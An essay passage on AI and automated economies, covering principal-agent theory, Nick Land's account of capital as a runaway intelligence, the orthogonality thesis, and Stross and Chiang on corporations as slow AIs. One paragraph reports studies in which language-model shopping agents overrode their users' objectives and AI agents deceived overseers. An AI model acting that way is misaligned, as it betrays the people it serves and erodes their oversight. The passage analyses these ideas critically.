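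Companies run by people have found gaps of this kind. American and European regulators measured diesel cars' exhaust in a laboratory, so Volkswagen installed software that recognized the test and cleaned up the exhaust only during it. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had fitted the software to about 11 million cars before researchers at West Virginia University tested some on ordinary roads. The scandal cost the company more than $30 billion.

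That case supports Alexander on how easily a rule can miss its purpose. But it counts against the word "always", because governments can amend their rules, punish a company afterwards and use clever software of their own. To be unbeatable, a company would have to get around all of these for as long as it operated. These remedies fail when the first loophole does permanent damage. Brazil can't save a forest by amending its law after the forest is gone.

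Another reader asked what the ascended economy added to the ordinary fear of machines smarter than people. Murphy, a frequent commenter, answered that it makes the fear easier to take seriously. In Murphy's view, people who insist that an intelligent machine would outgrow a stupid goal will readily believe that a profit-seeking company would do something monstrous. That is a good reason to tell the story, but it isn't evidence that the story will come true.

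### Do smarter agents cost their owners more?

Owners lost direct control of many companies long before anyone automated them. In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means classified 44% of the 200 largest American companies outside banking as controlled by their managers. Later economists call the owner the principal and the manager the agent. The two want different things, and the principal can't see everything the agent does, so the agent can collect an agency rent, which is a reward larger than the one needed to hire the agent.

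Hanson applied this theory to AI in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a 2019 reply to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had warned that machines would become extremely good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit, while people gradually lost any influence over society's direction. Hanson took this to mean that people would lose more and more to their agents until they were worse off than before. He saw no support for that in the economics. He expected agents who did twice as much for their principals to take about twice as much for themselves, which would still leave the principals ahead.

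Research on agency finds that agents are more troublesome under some conditions, such as when their actions are hidden, their results are noisy, they have no close substitutes, or they can easily coordinate with each other. Intelligence is not one of these conditions. Hanson wrote that most models already assume agents who reason perfectly, and that these models typically find modest losses. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs help to run the kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would do worse with cleverer ministers.

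History has examples on both sides. Louis XIV of France came to the throne at four, and Cardinal Mazarin governed for him for most of his youth. Mazarin left one of the largest private fortunes in France, but Louis got his kingdom. Edward V of England became king in 1483 at twelve. His uncle Richard, whose job was to protect him, took the crown within three months, and Edward disappeared. Mazarin's fortune was an agency rent, but the theory of agency rents was not built to predict gains like Richard's, because he had stopped working for the king altogether.

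Christiano's concern doesn't require large rents either. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while the part that people control falls from 95% to 20%. The amount they control rises from 95 to 200, so they are more than twice as rich, but machines now control most of what happens. Hanson granted that AIs that earn income might save it and eventually control most capital. He called this a well-known worry, different from Christiano's. It is also the outcome that the stockholders of last resort were supposed to prevent, so Hanson's argument about agents gives those stockholders little protection.

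Another reason for caution about the economic models is that nearly all of them assume the principal knows every action open to the agent. This leaves out the case Alexander feared, in which a company thinks of something nobody thought to forbid. The models also usually assume that a court will enforce the contract, and they seldom describe a principal less capable than the agent. Hanson dismissed such objections as generic excuses, since no body of research can cover every combination of assumptions. He is right that critics should say which difference matters and why. These differences seem large enough to matter when a principal can't foresee what the agent might do and can't take it to court afterwards.

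One answer to the point about courts is that people who found that machines broke their contracts would stop hiring them, so contracts are likely to be enforceable as long as people use AI agents. But the owners have to find out in time. Deiseach, one of Alexander's commenters, expected that owners whose company was making money would not test their authority, and would learn how much control they had given away only when they first disagreed with the software. By then the software might reply that obeying them would breach its duty to the business.

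Experiments have begun to replace some of this guesswork. A comment under *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* reproduces the abstract of a 2023 study by Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson, who gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task. Agents built on both models overrode the objectives of the person they were shopping for. GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training, so in this test the conflict came from values its developer had given it, not from greed. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) cites later evidence that AI agents sometimes disclose information selectively or deceive their overseers when their objectives differ. It recommends the economists' principal-agent framework wherever an agent has both hidden information and conflicting goals. Neither source shows how large the losses would be in a company worth billions.

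### Few owners, many shares

The people who ultimately own the stock may also be very few. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households hold nearly nine tenths of household-owned shares. Even if all profits went to people, most people could therefore receive little or nothing. Onyomi was not worried by this, because people the rich no longer employed could keep trading with one another. Other commenters objected that such an economy needs land and raw materials, which the owners of the machines might already hold.

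As a remedy, Alexander proposed that governments or charities give every citizen a few shares. Russia tried something similar in 1992, when the government issued each citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers at once, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of Russian industry. People who need money now have a good reason to sell a claim on future profits, so equal ownership may not last unless the law forbids selling.

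The roboticist Hans Moravec had proposed a tax instead. In *Robot* (1999), he expected fully automated companies to outcompete human workers in every essential job. Governments would tax the companies and pay the money out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. A future pension is harder to sell than a voucher, and the scheme works even if the companies have no human shareholders, but it needs a government that can make them pay.

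It would also need much larger profits than companies make today. The American corporate income tax raised about $530 billion in 2024, or roughly $1,600 per resident. If the economy and profits both grew tenfold and the tax rate stayed the same, the tax would raise about $16,000 per resident.

The payments in Moravec's plan would depend on politics. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil money. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it, so each person received $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Voters can replace a governor, and under Moravec's plan their votes would be the main protection for their income.

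One commenter on Slate Star Codex, FacelessCraven, thought governments could go further and take an automated company's shares. Once the company had bought most of its own stock, a new law could order it to hand over 99% of those shares to the public, and a program built to obey the law would comply. Deiseach replied that other companies would fight such a law in court, fearing that the government would take their shares next. A government that can protect people from machine companies in this way can also take shares from human owners.

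Owners can also keep their property and income yet have little influence. Alexander's review of *Age of Em* includes an em who retires on savings of $10, which earn ten cents a year at 1% interest. Running an em at normal speed costs $100 a year, so this em can afford only a thousandth of that speed and lives through about one week every twenty years. A war could begin and end before it noticed. People who own shares in companies run by much faster machines would have a milder version of the same problem.

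### Who is paid

A fall in the labor share, the part of a country's income that goes to workers, could be a sign that machines are already pushing people out of the American economy. By one common measure, employee pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, it fell from about 58% in 1970 to close to half in recent years.

The other half includes more than profit. About a sixth of gross domestic income covers the wear of buildings and equipment, and that part grows when companies buy chips they will replace within a few years. Some goes to the government in sales and property taxes, and some to self-employed people, whose earnings are partly pay for their own work. Executives' bonuses count as employee pay. The fall since 1970 is still reasonable evidence that more of the country's income comes from owning things and less from working for someone else, but it can't show how much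 of that change AI has caused.

The labor share is an unreliable measure of human control. It would be zero in a country where machines did all the work, even if every citizen held an equal number of shares and could vote to dismiss any machine manager. It can also be very high where software is in charge. An AI model decides what the café in Stockholm sells, but the café loses money, so its baristas receive more in wages than the business earns after paying its suppliers.

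## Nick Land's picture of capital as a runaway intelligence

By 1993 Nick Land thought it hardly mattered who owned the machines. In "Machinic Desire", he described even the richest investors as parts of a mechanism for doubling ten billion dollars, and he expected financial software to replace them. He wrote that ownership had spread across so many anonymous holders that it was as "vacuously nominal" as democratic sovereignty.

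Land uses "capital" to mean the whole process in which profits buy better equipment and the equipment brings in more profit. He claims that this process already behaves like an intelligence, that it has been growing inside human society for about five centuries, and that it will eventually leave people behind. Land (2014) said in a conference talk, *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, that the question in its title had guided him for twenty years. Two things are teleologically identical if they have the same end, and Land thinks uncontrolled economic growth and the building of artificial minds are a single development with a single end. He developed this account of capital before he became a leading writer of neoreaction, a far-right movement that rejects democracy, and the account doesn't depend on those politics.

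### Positive feedback

A thermostat turns the heating off when a room gets too warm and on when it gets too cold. This is negative feedback, in which a system's output counteracts any drift from a set point. In positive feedback, the output strengthens whatever produced it. A mill owner who makes cloth more cheaply sells more of it, spends the profit on better looms, and then makes cloth more cheaply still. The growing trade also pays for ships and canals, which open new markets and justify larger mills.

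"Machinic Desire" describes families and states as working like thermostats, while markets and machines escape their control. Land still used this distinction in 2017, when he compared the apparent loss of control over events to a brake failure. He added that thinking takes time, so a society that keeps speeding up has less and less time to decide how to respond.

The 1993 essay also likens people to the clay in a hypothesis about the origin of life, a comparison Land took from Hans Moravec. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had suggested that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were clay crystals. In his account, carbon molecules formed on the crystals and at first depended on them, but gradually took over the copying until they no longer needed the clay.

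Land's best-known phrase, that the history of capitalism is an invasion from the future, sounds like a claim that later events cause earlier ones, and d'Ancona calls this understanding of time near-mystical. Land's later work suggests a more ordinary reading. The price of a share is a forecast, so a company with nothing to sell can raise a billion dollars because investors expect profits in ten years. Investors' beliefs about factories that do not exist yet then determine where people work and what they build today, even when those beliefs are wrong. British investors in the 1840s, for example, paid for railways that never earned back their cost.

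Land comes closest to describing an economy without consumers in "Meltdown", which he presented in 1994. He writes that investors can profit from capital only by obeying its rule of maximum profit, and that as they do, unproductive consumption becomes marginal. He adds that every company wants its customers to spend lavishly, while the system as a whole needs them to hold back. His claim that the system needs restraint holds when the economy is working at full capacity, because steel used for yachts can't be used for factories, but not in a slump, when firms with unsold goods have little reason to build anything.

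People appear in the essay as "a problem, drag". Land also gives dates for their removal. He lists ten thresholds in the history of capitalism: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The gaps between them are 256 years, 128, 64 and so on, each half as long as the one before. If the series continued for ever, the gaps would add up to

256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + … = 512 years

which puts the end of the process in 2012. Soon afterwards comes the sentence "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

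With ordinary positive feedback, each doubling takes the same time. An economy that grows by 3% a year, for example, doubles about every 23 years. A quantity can reach infinity by a fixed date only if each doubling is quicker than the last. World population followed roughly that pattern for centuries, because more people produced more food and more inventions, which supported more people. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended the curve and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population on that day was about 8.3 billion, because the feedback had weakened in the 1960s, when families in one country after another began to have fewer children.

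Land's own date passed too, and "Teleoplexy", which he published two years later, gives no new one. In another essay of the 1990s, "CyberGothic", he had conceded that even very complex machines could not yet reproduce by themselves and so remained parasites on human society.

### The detour

"Teleoplexy", which Urbanomic published, has 21 short numbered paragraphs. It contains none of the vampires and killer robots of the Warwick essays, and its first paragraph starts from Böhm-Bawerk's theory of roundabout production, which dates from the 1880s.

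Böhm-Bawerk explained roundabout production with a farmer who lives some distance from a spring. The farmer can walk there whenever he is thirsty and drink from his hands. He can also make a pail and carry home a day's water, or fell trees, hollow out the trunks and lay a channel to his house. Suppose that drinking from his hands takes an hour a day and the pail cuts this to 15 minutes. If the pail takes ten hours to make, he recovers that time in about two weeks. The channel saves the last 15 minutes, but if it takes 200 hours to build, he has to use it for 800 days before he saves any time overall.

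Böhm-Bawerk thought that longer detours usually produce more, but that each extension adds less than the one before. People also want a reward for waiting, and he used this to explain interest. The farmer will therefore stop lengthening the detour at some point. If he expects to move away next year, he will make the pail and leave the trees standing, because he values the channel only for the water he will drink.

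Land keeps the detour but removes the thirsty farmer it was meant to serve. His economy resembles a channel that waters trees, which are made into more channels to water more trees. Karl Marx had described something similar in *Capital* (1867), and Land names him as a forerunner. A weaver who sells cloth and buys bread with the money can stop there, because the bread is what he wanted. Marx wrote this as C–M–C, from a commodity through money to another commodity. A merchant who buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110 follows M–C–M′, where M′ is the larger sum. This sequence has no built-in end, since the merchant can start again with £110 just as he did with £100.

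In paragraph 7, Land calls the result a reversal of means and ends, in which the means of production become the ends of production. He says religious, conservative and socialist critics of the modern world have always accused it of this. He agrees with their description but doesn't see it as a problem. When another writer argued that the economy ought to serve something beyond itself, Land replied on his blog, *Xenosystems*, that the alternative to this reversal was to keep the world stupid.

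### Teleoplexy and the price system

In paragraph 8 Land coins "teleoplexy" for capital's apparently purposeful growth. Biologists use a similar word, teleonomy, for the way a heart seems designed to pump blood even though natural selection produced it. Land says teleoplexy is indistinguishable from teleonomy, but in the same passage he calls it an inverted purpose, a purpose that changes purposes, and a simulation of purpose. Something that only simulates a purpose doesn't have one, so these descriptions can't all be true in the same sense.

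He adds that teleoplexy is "indistinguishable from intelligence" and comes in degrees, like speed or temperature. It rises with complexity, efficiency and the number of connections in a system, and it shows up in markets through productivity, competitiveness and asset prices. Land says accelerationism will eventually have to measure it, "or disintegrate trying", but he admits that nobody can do so yet.

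Paragraph 14 describes how such a process could direct itself. Friedrich Hayek had argued in 1945 that prices carry knowledge no single person has. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing about the mine. Land asks what would happen if prices came to measure how much each investment speeds up technology. Money would flow into automation, then into machines that copy and improve themselves, and finally into an intelligence explosion. He expected this to require a currency outside political control, probably a digital one.

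Suppose a bakery returns 5% a year and a chip factory returns 20%. Investors fund chip factories, engineers use the chips to design better chips, and the next factory earns even more. Investors can therefore help bring about an intelligence explosion without wanting one.

In paragraph 17, Land expects what he calls a defective concept of ownership to hide new agents from view. The law divides the world into persons and property, and it treats a self-directing business as something that belongs to somebody. Land also distrusts economic statistics. In paragraph 18, he points out that official figures may count the computers and 3D printers that households buy as consumer goods. Their owners can use them to produce things, so a family could be building up capital while appearing to consume.

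### Testing the argument

Land never sets out his argument in order. Put together from the texts, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Capitalism keeps diverting resources from consumption into better equipment.
2. Better equipment makes the next diversion easier, so the process speeds up.
3. Improving the equipment thereby becomes the purpose of production.
4. Prices guide the improvement, and this guidance is a form of intelligence.
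5. Capital is therefore an intelligence whose purpose is its own growth.

If resources were moving away from consumption, investment should take a growing share of output. According to the World Bank, it has taken roughly a quarter of world output since the 1970s, with no clear upward trend. Equipment has improved enormously, but people have gone on consuming most of what it makes. Land could answer that the statistics miss the capital hidden in people's homes, but there would have to be a very large amount of it, growing faster than everything else households buy.

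China comes closer to his description. Investment has taken more than 40% of its output in most years since the mid-2000s, and household consumption has taken a smaller share than in almost any other large economy. But the Chinese government did much to cause this by keeping interest on savings low and steering bank loans towards industry and construction. The Soviet Union under Stalin also put heavy industry ahead of consumer goods. Both governments overrode market prices, whereas in Land's account market prices drive the reversal.

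The evidence for acceleration is mixed as well. Growth was much faster in the twentieth century than in the sixteenth. But American output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, and its doubling time of roughly 35 years has not shortened, though AI may change that. As further evidence, Land's "Meltdown" lists political systems that tried to contain world trade and failed, from the Holy Roman Empire through Napoleon's blockade of Britain to the Soviet bloc. He leaves out the counterexample of the First World War and the tariffs that followed, which broke up a highly integrated world economy. Trade did not regain its prewar share of world output until the 1970s.

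Even steady acceleration would not prove that capital has a purpose. A forest fire spreads faster and faster because it dries the wood around it, and dry wood burns more easily. Saying that the fire grows in order to grow, as Land says of capital, would add nothing to this description of how it spreads.

Land borrowed much from cybernetics, but he attributes purpose to positive feedback, which the field's founders thought could not produce purpose. In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow argued that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback. A torpedo that steers towards the sound of a ship has a goal in their sense because it detects and corrects its errors, whereas positive feedback only makes errors larger.

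Land could repair the argument by adding competition. Companies correct errors by dropping products that lose money, and those that don't go bankrupt. The economist Armen Alchian pointed out in 1950 that the surviving companies would look as if they had pursued profit even if their managers had acted at random. Biologists call this kind of apparent purpose teleonomy, and a company's staff may not share it. But this competition takes place between companies. There is only one world economy, and it has never had to compete against others, so it does not automatically share the apparent purpose of the companies within it.

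Prices coordinate people in ways no planner could, and it is reasonable to call that a kind of intelligence. But the chip factory earns 20% because somebody pays for chips, and as long as the money comes from families who want telephones, prices direct investment towards telephones. Prices reward nothing except growth in von Neumann's model only because he assumed that producers reinvest everything beyond their workers' upkeep. In paragraph 14 Land describes what prices would do after the reversal, but not how the reversal would happen.

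### A definition that cannot lose

In 2014 Land still accepted that he might be wrong. "Teleoplexy" treats the runaway as an expectation that could be confirmed or disconfirmed, and paragraph 19 lists ways to prevent one. A state, company or research institute might reach advanced AI first and stop the process, perhaps in the name of Friendly AI. He even thought left-wing accelerationists might capture a state for that purpose.

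In a 2013 manifesto, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams proposed speeding up technology while abolishing capitalism. Land replied in his 2017 introduction that anything able to feed acceleration consistently is capital by nature, and that anti-capitalist acceleration is therefore impossible. If a socialist government sped up technology, he would count its laboratories as capital.

The American moon programme exposes a problem with Land's definition of capital. In 1963 the programme bought more than half of the integrated circuits that American firms produced, which helped to make the new chips reliable and cheap. NASA wanted to land astronauts on the moon and had no shareholders to pay. If its spending counts as capital because it sped up technology, then capital doesn't need markets, profit or private owners, and the claim that capital drives acceleration becomes true by definition. If it doesn't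 count, something other than capital can speed up technology. *A Marxist heresy?* cites the sociologist Hartmut Rosa, who sees acceleration as the basic experience of modern life as a whole. On that view, science, war and government all contribute to acceleration, and historians have to find out how much each contributed.

### The orthogonality thesis

Land's claim that growth and intelligence are the only real ends conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom named in 2012 and many AI safety researchers accept. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. A superintelligence could, for example, have no goal except making paperclips. The idea goes back to David Hume, who wrote that reason is the slave of the passions.

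If Bostrom is right, an artificial intelligence could in principle care about people, though it might be hard to build one that does. Land thinks any such goal is a restraint that a sufficiently intelligent machine would throw off. He argued for this on *Xenosystems* in 2013 and 2014, claiming that in nature every final goal began as a useful intermediate one that grew out of proportion. For example, animals with a taste for sugar got more energy and left more offspring, and people now eat cake for pleasure. He concluded that the intermediate goals on which different agents converge, such as gaining resources and becoming more intelligent, are the only real purposes.

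But cake, music and mathematics are now final goals for some people, whatever their origin, and people give up money and safety for them. The goals evolution has produced also don't settle which goals are possible. Agents with different goals may still act alike for a very long time. A superintelligence whose goal was a human paradise and one whose goal was paperclips might both spend their first million years building power stations around stars, and someone who watched only those years could conclude, as Land does, that the power stations were the final goal.

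Land next argues that a mind intelligent enough to redesign itself would also examine its goals, so no machine could be both all-powerful and stupid enough to keep pursuing paperclips. His example is human beings, who invented contraception even though evolution selected them for copying their genes. The example is weaker than it looks, because people never had the goal of copying their genes. They had desires for sex, company and food, which used to lead to offspring, and they have kept those desires. The example therefore shows that it is hard to give an agent the goal one intends, not that agents abandon the goals they have.

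Bostrom expected an intelligent agent to protect its goal. Suppose a machine predicts that it will make a billion paperclips if it keeps its present goal and none if it replaces that goal with philosophy. It has to judge the change by its present goal, and by that standard the change would be a disaster. Reflection would help the machine see this. The reply assumes that the machine has a clear and separate goal, which is difficult to build, and Land is more convincing when he doubts that real machines will have one.

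AI researchers had used the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, to show why an agent would preserve its values. Land imagines a different pill that makes Gandhi far more intelligent but may also change his values in ways he can't foresee, since he would need the pill to understand the changes. Land says that anyone who refuses it trusts something more than intelligence and will lose to those who accept. He calls the desire to take the pill the will-to-think.

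But Gandhi has more than two choices. He could look for a safer pill, take a small dose, or first try to work out which changes he would regret. People do this when they choose a university or decide whether to join a religious order. The example does show that most human values are vague and that thinking changes them, which a simple picture of fixed goals leaves out. A rabbit has no opinion on what to do with the energy of distant stars, and it would have to become much more intelligent to form one. Intelligence and goals may therefore be partly connected, which would make both Bostrom's view that they are independent and Land's view that they are one and the same too simple.

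Land's remark about losing doesn't depend on the rest of his case. Agents that reinvest everything will come to own more and more, as the mathematics charity would. Pure growth could then prevail without any agent reasoning its way out of its values. This is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, but the danger comes from competition. Whether it happens depends on how freely the agents can compete, which governments and owners can influence.

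### Fisher: capital needs a human face

The cultural theorist Mark Fisher had belonged to Land's circle at Warwick and admired him. In *Terminator vs Avatar* (2012), he called Land "our Nietzsche" and the kind of opponent the left needed. He also thought Land had fatally misread the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, from whom both men had taken their theory of capitalism.

Deleuze and Guattari described capitalism as doing two things at once. It pulls people and things out of their traditional places, which they called deterritorialization. A factory, for example, draws workers out of villages and loosens the hold of church and family. Capitalism also has to replace what it dissolves, which they called reterritorialization. The same workers get a national flag, a suburban home and advertisements full of happy families. Fisher complains that Land kept deterritorialization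 and treated reterritorialization as a leftover. In Fisher's view, capital can't eventually discard its human face, because without these improvised traditions it would stop being capitalism.

Fisher supported this by pointing to what had happened since "Meltdown". Land had expected capital to be unmasked as a machine. Instead, computer companies used cute pop songs to sell their products, and popular culture went back to recycling its past. Fisher also disputed that capitalism is a free market. Companies as dominant as Microsoft and Walmart can suppress competition, and he thought much of the apparent innovation concealed stagnation.

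Fisher was right about those years, and he explains them better than Land does. His stronger claim, that capital can never do without its human side, is harder to defend. Advertisers show happy families because families buy things, and employers put up with workers' attachments because they need workers. If machines did the work and placed the orders, those reasons would weaken. Land himself wrote that machines still depended on human society, so the two disagree mainly about whether that dependence is permanent. Fisher wrote as if it were essential to capitalism, but it is only known to be true of capitalism so far.

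In *The Ecstasy of Acceleration* (2022), Linartas Tuomas argues that Land traces real tendencies of capitalism persuasively, but that contradictions in his theory give good reason to doubt the break between capital and human subjectivity that he celebrates.

### Brassier: who is supposed to accelerate?

Ray Brassier, who co-edited Land's collected essays, criticised them in a talk at Goldsmiths in September 2010. Xenogothic's *XG Reading Group 2.2* goes through the talk and quotes its central question: "under what conditions could you will the impossibility of willing?"

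Land urges his readers to speed capital up, which is hard to reconcile with his view of the mind. Kant had argued that people know things only as they appear to a human mind, never as they are in themselves. In Land's version, human thought is itself an appearance, and capital is the hidden process that produces it. If so, people don't steer capital and can't step outside it to see what it is. If they can't affect the process, Land's advice is pointless, and if they can, the process is less independent than he says. Xenogothic compares people in this theory to a car, with something else pressing the accelerator.

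If capital produces people's beliefs and conceals its own workings, as Land holds, then it also produced his belief about capital, and he has no obvious way to show that this belief is less of an illusion than anyone else's. He almost accepts this in the last paragraph of "Teleoplexy", where he writes that only the runaway intelligence itself could understand what it is.

Xenogothic allows that human powerlessness may be what Land meant to convey. Some of his younger followers, who call themselves unconditional accelerationists, accept this and keep the prediction without the advice. The philosopher Vincent Lê makes a related point in *The no-human future* (2026), which contrasts Land's much darker vision with that of the terrorists and technology enthusiasts who treat accelerationism as a weapon. Keeping only the prediction answers Brassier's question about advice, because a prediction doesn't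 require anybody to will anything, but it doesn't answer his question about evidence.

Spike Art Magazine defends Land on different grounds, arguing that his scenario has in some sense already arrived, though in a duller form than he imagined, as weaker protection for workers and a slow erosion of human thinking. These are real grievances, but they fit many theories of capitalism, including Fisher's. A wage cut that makes an owner richer is evidence that some people have power over others, and it supports Land's picture only if the owner has no more say in the cut than the worker does.

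### What Alexander took from Land

Alexander kept the idea of production without human ends. His machine economy, like Land's capital, grows because its parts do, whether or not anyone enjoys the results. Both writers also noticed that regulating an economy and controlling an AI are similar problems. Land told his audience in 2014 that AI researchers had turned from building intelligence to protecting people from it, and that their arguments followed old disputes about free markets. He sympathised with the economy or AI that others wanted to control, unlike Alexander, who sympathised with the people trying to control it.

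Alexander replaced Land's single, abstract agent with firms and algorithms, which made the idea much easier to examine. A reader can ask who buys the batteries, who owns the battery maker and what happens if the robots need too much steel. No one can ask such questions about Land's circuit, because it stands for all of modern history. Alexander also starts with an ordinary company that serves human wants and asks how it could stop doing so, whereas Land thought the reversal of means and ends began around 1500 and that the workers and shareholders of every company since then have been serving capital.

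Land approved of an economy that ignored human needs, and on his blog he called organising society around them a degraded perversion. Alexander was alarmed by the same prospect and thought such an economy would be a dystopia.

Land would not approve of every machine economy, though. Alexander's loop of steel and mining robots could grow forever without either product improving, and by Land's measure endless copies of a mining robot would be a failure too.

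## Corporations as slow artificial intelligences: Charles Stross and Ted Chiang

Charles Stross and Ted Chiang found an artificial intelligence in the ordinary company, whereas Land looked for one in capitalism as a whole. If Stross and Chiang are right, an economy can start to serve goals that few people share long before anyone automates it.

### "Invaders from Mars"

On 10 December 2010 Stross published a blog post called "Invaders from Mars", about why so many voters feel powerless. He answered, admittedly whimsically, that companies now run the world in their own interest. *Corperate Sociopathy and Utopia* (2010) reprints the full text. Stross describes a company as a hive whose workers come and go but put its goals above their own while they belong to it. The hive seeks growth and profit and avoids pain, by which he means lawsuits, prosecution and a falling share price. It can also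 move to wherever taxes and wages are low. Ireland, for example, had just cut public spending brutally without raising its tax on companies, for fear that multinationals would leave. Stross wrote that people who cooperate with the hives can live very well and that the hives flatten those who resist.

Frase (2010), in *Marx's Theory of Alien Nation*, praised the post the same day and identified two stages in the history of corporations: the law first recognised companies as persons, and companies then captured democratic politics through open and hidden corruption.

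Two economists were less impressed, and their objections also apply to Stross's later talk. Boudreaux (2010), in *Open Letter to Charlie Stross*, replied that the description fits governments better. He argued that governments grow, enrich the people at the top and think no further than the next election, and that in the twentieth century they killed tens of millions of their own citizens. He wrote that he can refuse to buy from a company that doesn't share his priorities, but he has to obey the state. This is a good answer for anyone who can shop elsewhere, but it doesn't help a villager downstream of a chemical plant who never bought anything from the company.

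In his reply, which Futurismic (2010) quotes, Paul Krugman blamed people rather than corporate hives. He argued that the executives of failed firms such as Lehman Brothers had used their companies to enrich themselves, often bringing the firms down in the process. One of the site's readers compared a company to a car, arguing that if a drunk driver wrecks it, the driver should go to prison and nobody blames the car.

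### How a company becomes a slow AI

By 2017 Stross was comparing corporations to artificial intelligences instead of Martians. In his talk in Leipzig he dated the invention of artificial intelligence to some time between 1553 and 1844. He didn't explain the first year, but in 1553 London merchants sold shares to pay for a voyage in search of a northern sea route to China, and their venture became the Muscovy Company. In 1844 the British government created a register on which people could set up a company for a fee. Stross (2017) quotes the eighteenth-century lawyer Stewart Kyd, who wrote that a corporation outlives its members and can own property, make contracts and go to court, in many respects as an individual would.

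A company can also replace the people in it, much as a body replaces its cells. Stross thought this was true even of chief executives, and gave the example of the film producer Harvey Weinstein, whose company had fired him that October over accusations of sexual abuse. The example turned out to be a poor one, because the company went bankrupt within six months, but larger firms regularly change chief executives and carry on.

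Elon Musk had warned about an AI that maximises something trivial, and Stross replied that Musk already ran several. Tesla maximised batteries, since an electric car is a battery with wheels and seats, and SpaceX maximised payloads in orbit. Stross argued that both shared the underlying goal of a brewery or an insurance company, to bring in money, which he called as vital to a company as breathing is to a mammal.

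But mammals breathe only as much as they need to, and spend their effort on other things. A company likewise needs enough money to pay its bills, which doesn't make it a maximizer. That money can come from investors instead of revenue. Uber ran up operating losses of about $30 billion before its first annual operating profit in 2023, and investors kept funding it because they expected to gain later. Competition and impatient shareholders can push a company towards making as much money as possible, but the pressure varies. A family that owns a popular brewery may be able to ignore it for decades.

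Stross claimed that several industries together, rather than any single one, come close to being a pure paperclip maximizer, and his example was the car. Cars need petrol stations and pipelines, and these need oil, which he connected with the occupation of Iraq and a client dictatorship in Saudi Arabia. Cars also bring laws against jaywalking and towns built on a scale that suits drivers. Buses and trams work badly in spread-out towns, so more people have to drive. Together with road builders and accident insurers, he said, these form an ecosystem that kills about 1.25 million people a year as a side effect of selling cars. He said this rivalled the First World War. The war killed nine or ten million soldiers in a little over four years, so road deaths run at somewhat more than half that rate, but they have not stopped.

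Sprawl and driving do reinforce each other, and no one had to plan it. But the industries involved want different things. Oil companies gain from engines that burn more fuel, which put some car buyers off. Insurers pay out after crashes, and since 1959 American insurers have funded an institute that crash-tests cars and publishes the results, good and bad. Tesla takes a customer from the oil companies with each car it sells. A paperclip maximizer would not let its parts work against each other like this. The car business is closer to a coalition whose members all want more driving but disagree about much else.

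Stross's evidence on how companies get the laws they want also fits Krugman's account. Ernest Marples was Britain's transport minister in the early 1960s, when the government planned to close much of the railway network and was building motorways. He had a fortune from shares in a company that built motorways. That financial interest could explain a preference for roads without the idea that corporations are hive organisms.

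### Capture and delay

Stross credited laws with making cars much safer, noting that brakes on all four wheels were optional in the 1930s and seat belts were not standard in the 1950s. American road deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from about 5.5 in 1966, when Congress passed the first national vehicle safety law, to about 1.2 in 2024, though better roads and hospitals also helped. But he thought regulation still fails in two ways.

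Regulatory capture happens when regulators end up working for the industry they are supposed to control. A complicated industry needs regulators who understand it, and most people who understand it have worked in it. Stross's example was Ajit Pai, a former lawyer for the telephone company Verizon. Pai had just led the Federal Communications Commission, as its head, to abolish net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. But the rules he abolished came from his predecessor, Tom Wheeler, who had been the chief lobbyist for the cable industry and later for the mobile phone industry, so a regulator's old job is weak evidence of what that regulator will do.

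The other failure is delay. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, said in 1995 that it went through five years' worth of change every year. Stross applied this to the European rule that websites must warn visitors about cookies, the small files that track them. The rule arrived in 2011, but he thought it would have been useful in 1993 or 1996. At Berners-Lee's rate, that delay of 15 to 18 years amounts to 75 to 90 years of change, so Stross called the rule nearly a century too late. He added that Uber had operated for eight years before the European Court of Justice ruled, in the month of his talk, that it was a taxi service.

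Leaded petrol, which he mentions only in passing, is a better example than either. American filling stations began selling it in 1923, and doctors were warning about it within two years. For decades the industry paid for most of the research on its safety. The United States did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021. The product hardly changed over that period, so regulators can fall behind even when the technology isn't changing, although the ban did eventually reach every country.

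Stross conceded that real companies have several agendas, which weakens his comparison more than he suggested. A paperclip maximizer is dangerous because it has nothing to weigh against paperclips. A chief executive who wants a yacht, or a good reputation in town, may give up some profit to get it. Alexander's battery maker starts with this mixture of goals and loses it as automation replaces its people one by one.

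### Chiang's strawberry picker

Chiang came to the comparison from psychology, where patients with a mental illness have "insight" if they recognise that they are ill. He extends the word to mean stepping back from what one is doing and asking whether it is a good idea, as almost every adult has done. He thinks this would be the best test of whether an AI thinks at a human level. Musk's strawberry-picking AI fails the test because, although it can solve problems that no human can, it never considers whether covering the planet with strawberry fields makes anyone better off. Chiang found that combination odd until he decided that corporations were machines of the same kind and already surrounded him.

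Chiang conceded that corporations don't run by themselves and that the people in charge presumably have insight, but he argued that the market doesn't reward them for using it. Managers are expected to replace their own judgment of what is good with whatever sells, and he thought this gradually erodes their capacity for insight. He thought governments should supply the missing restraint, but technology companies had grown up with the idea, from a 1996 manifesto by John Perry Barlow, that governments had no authority over the internet. Chiang saw this as a second similarity between corporations and AI, because people who worry about AI also assume that nobody will be able to switch it off.

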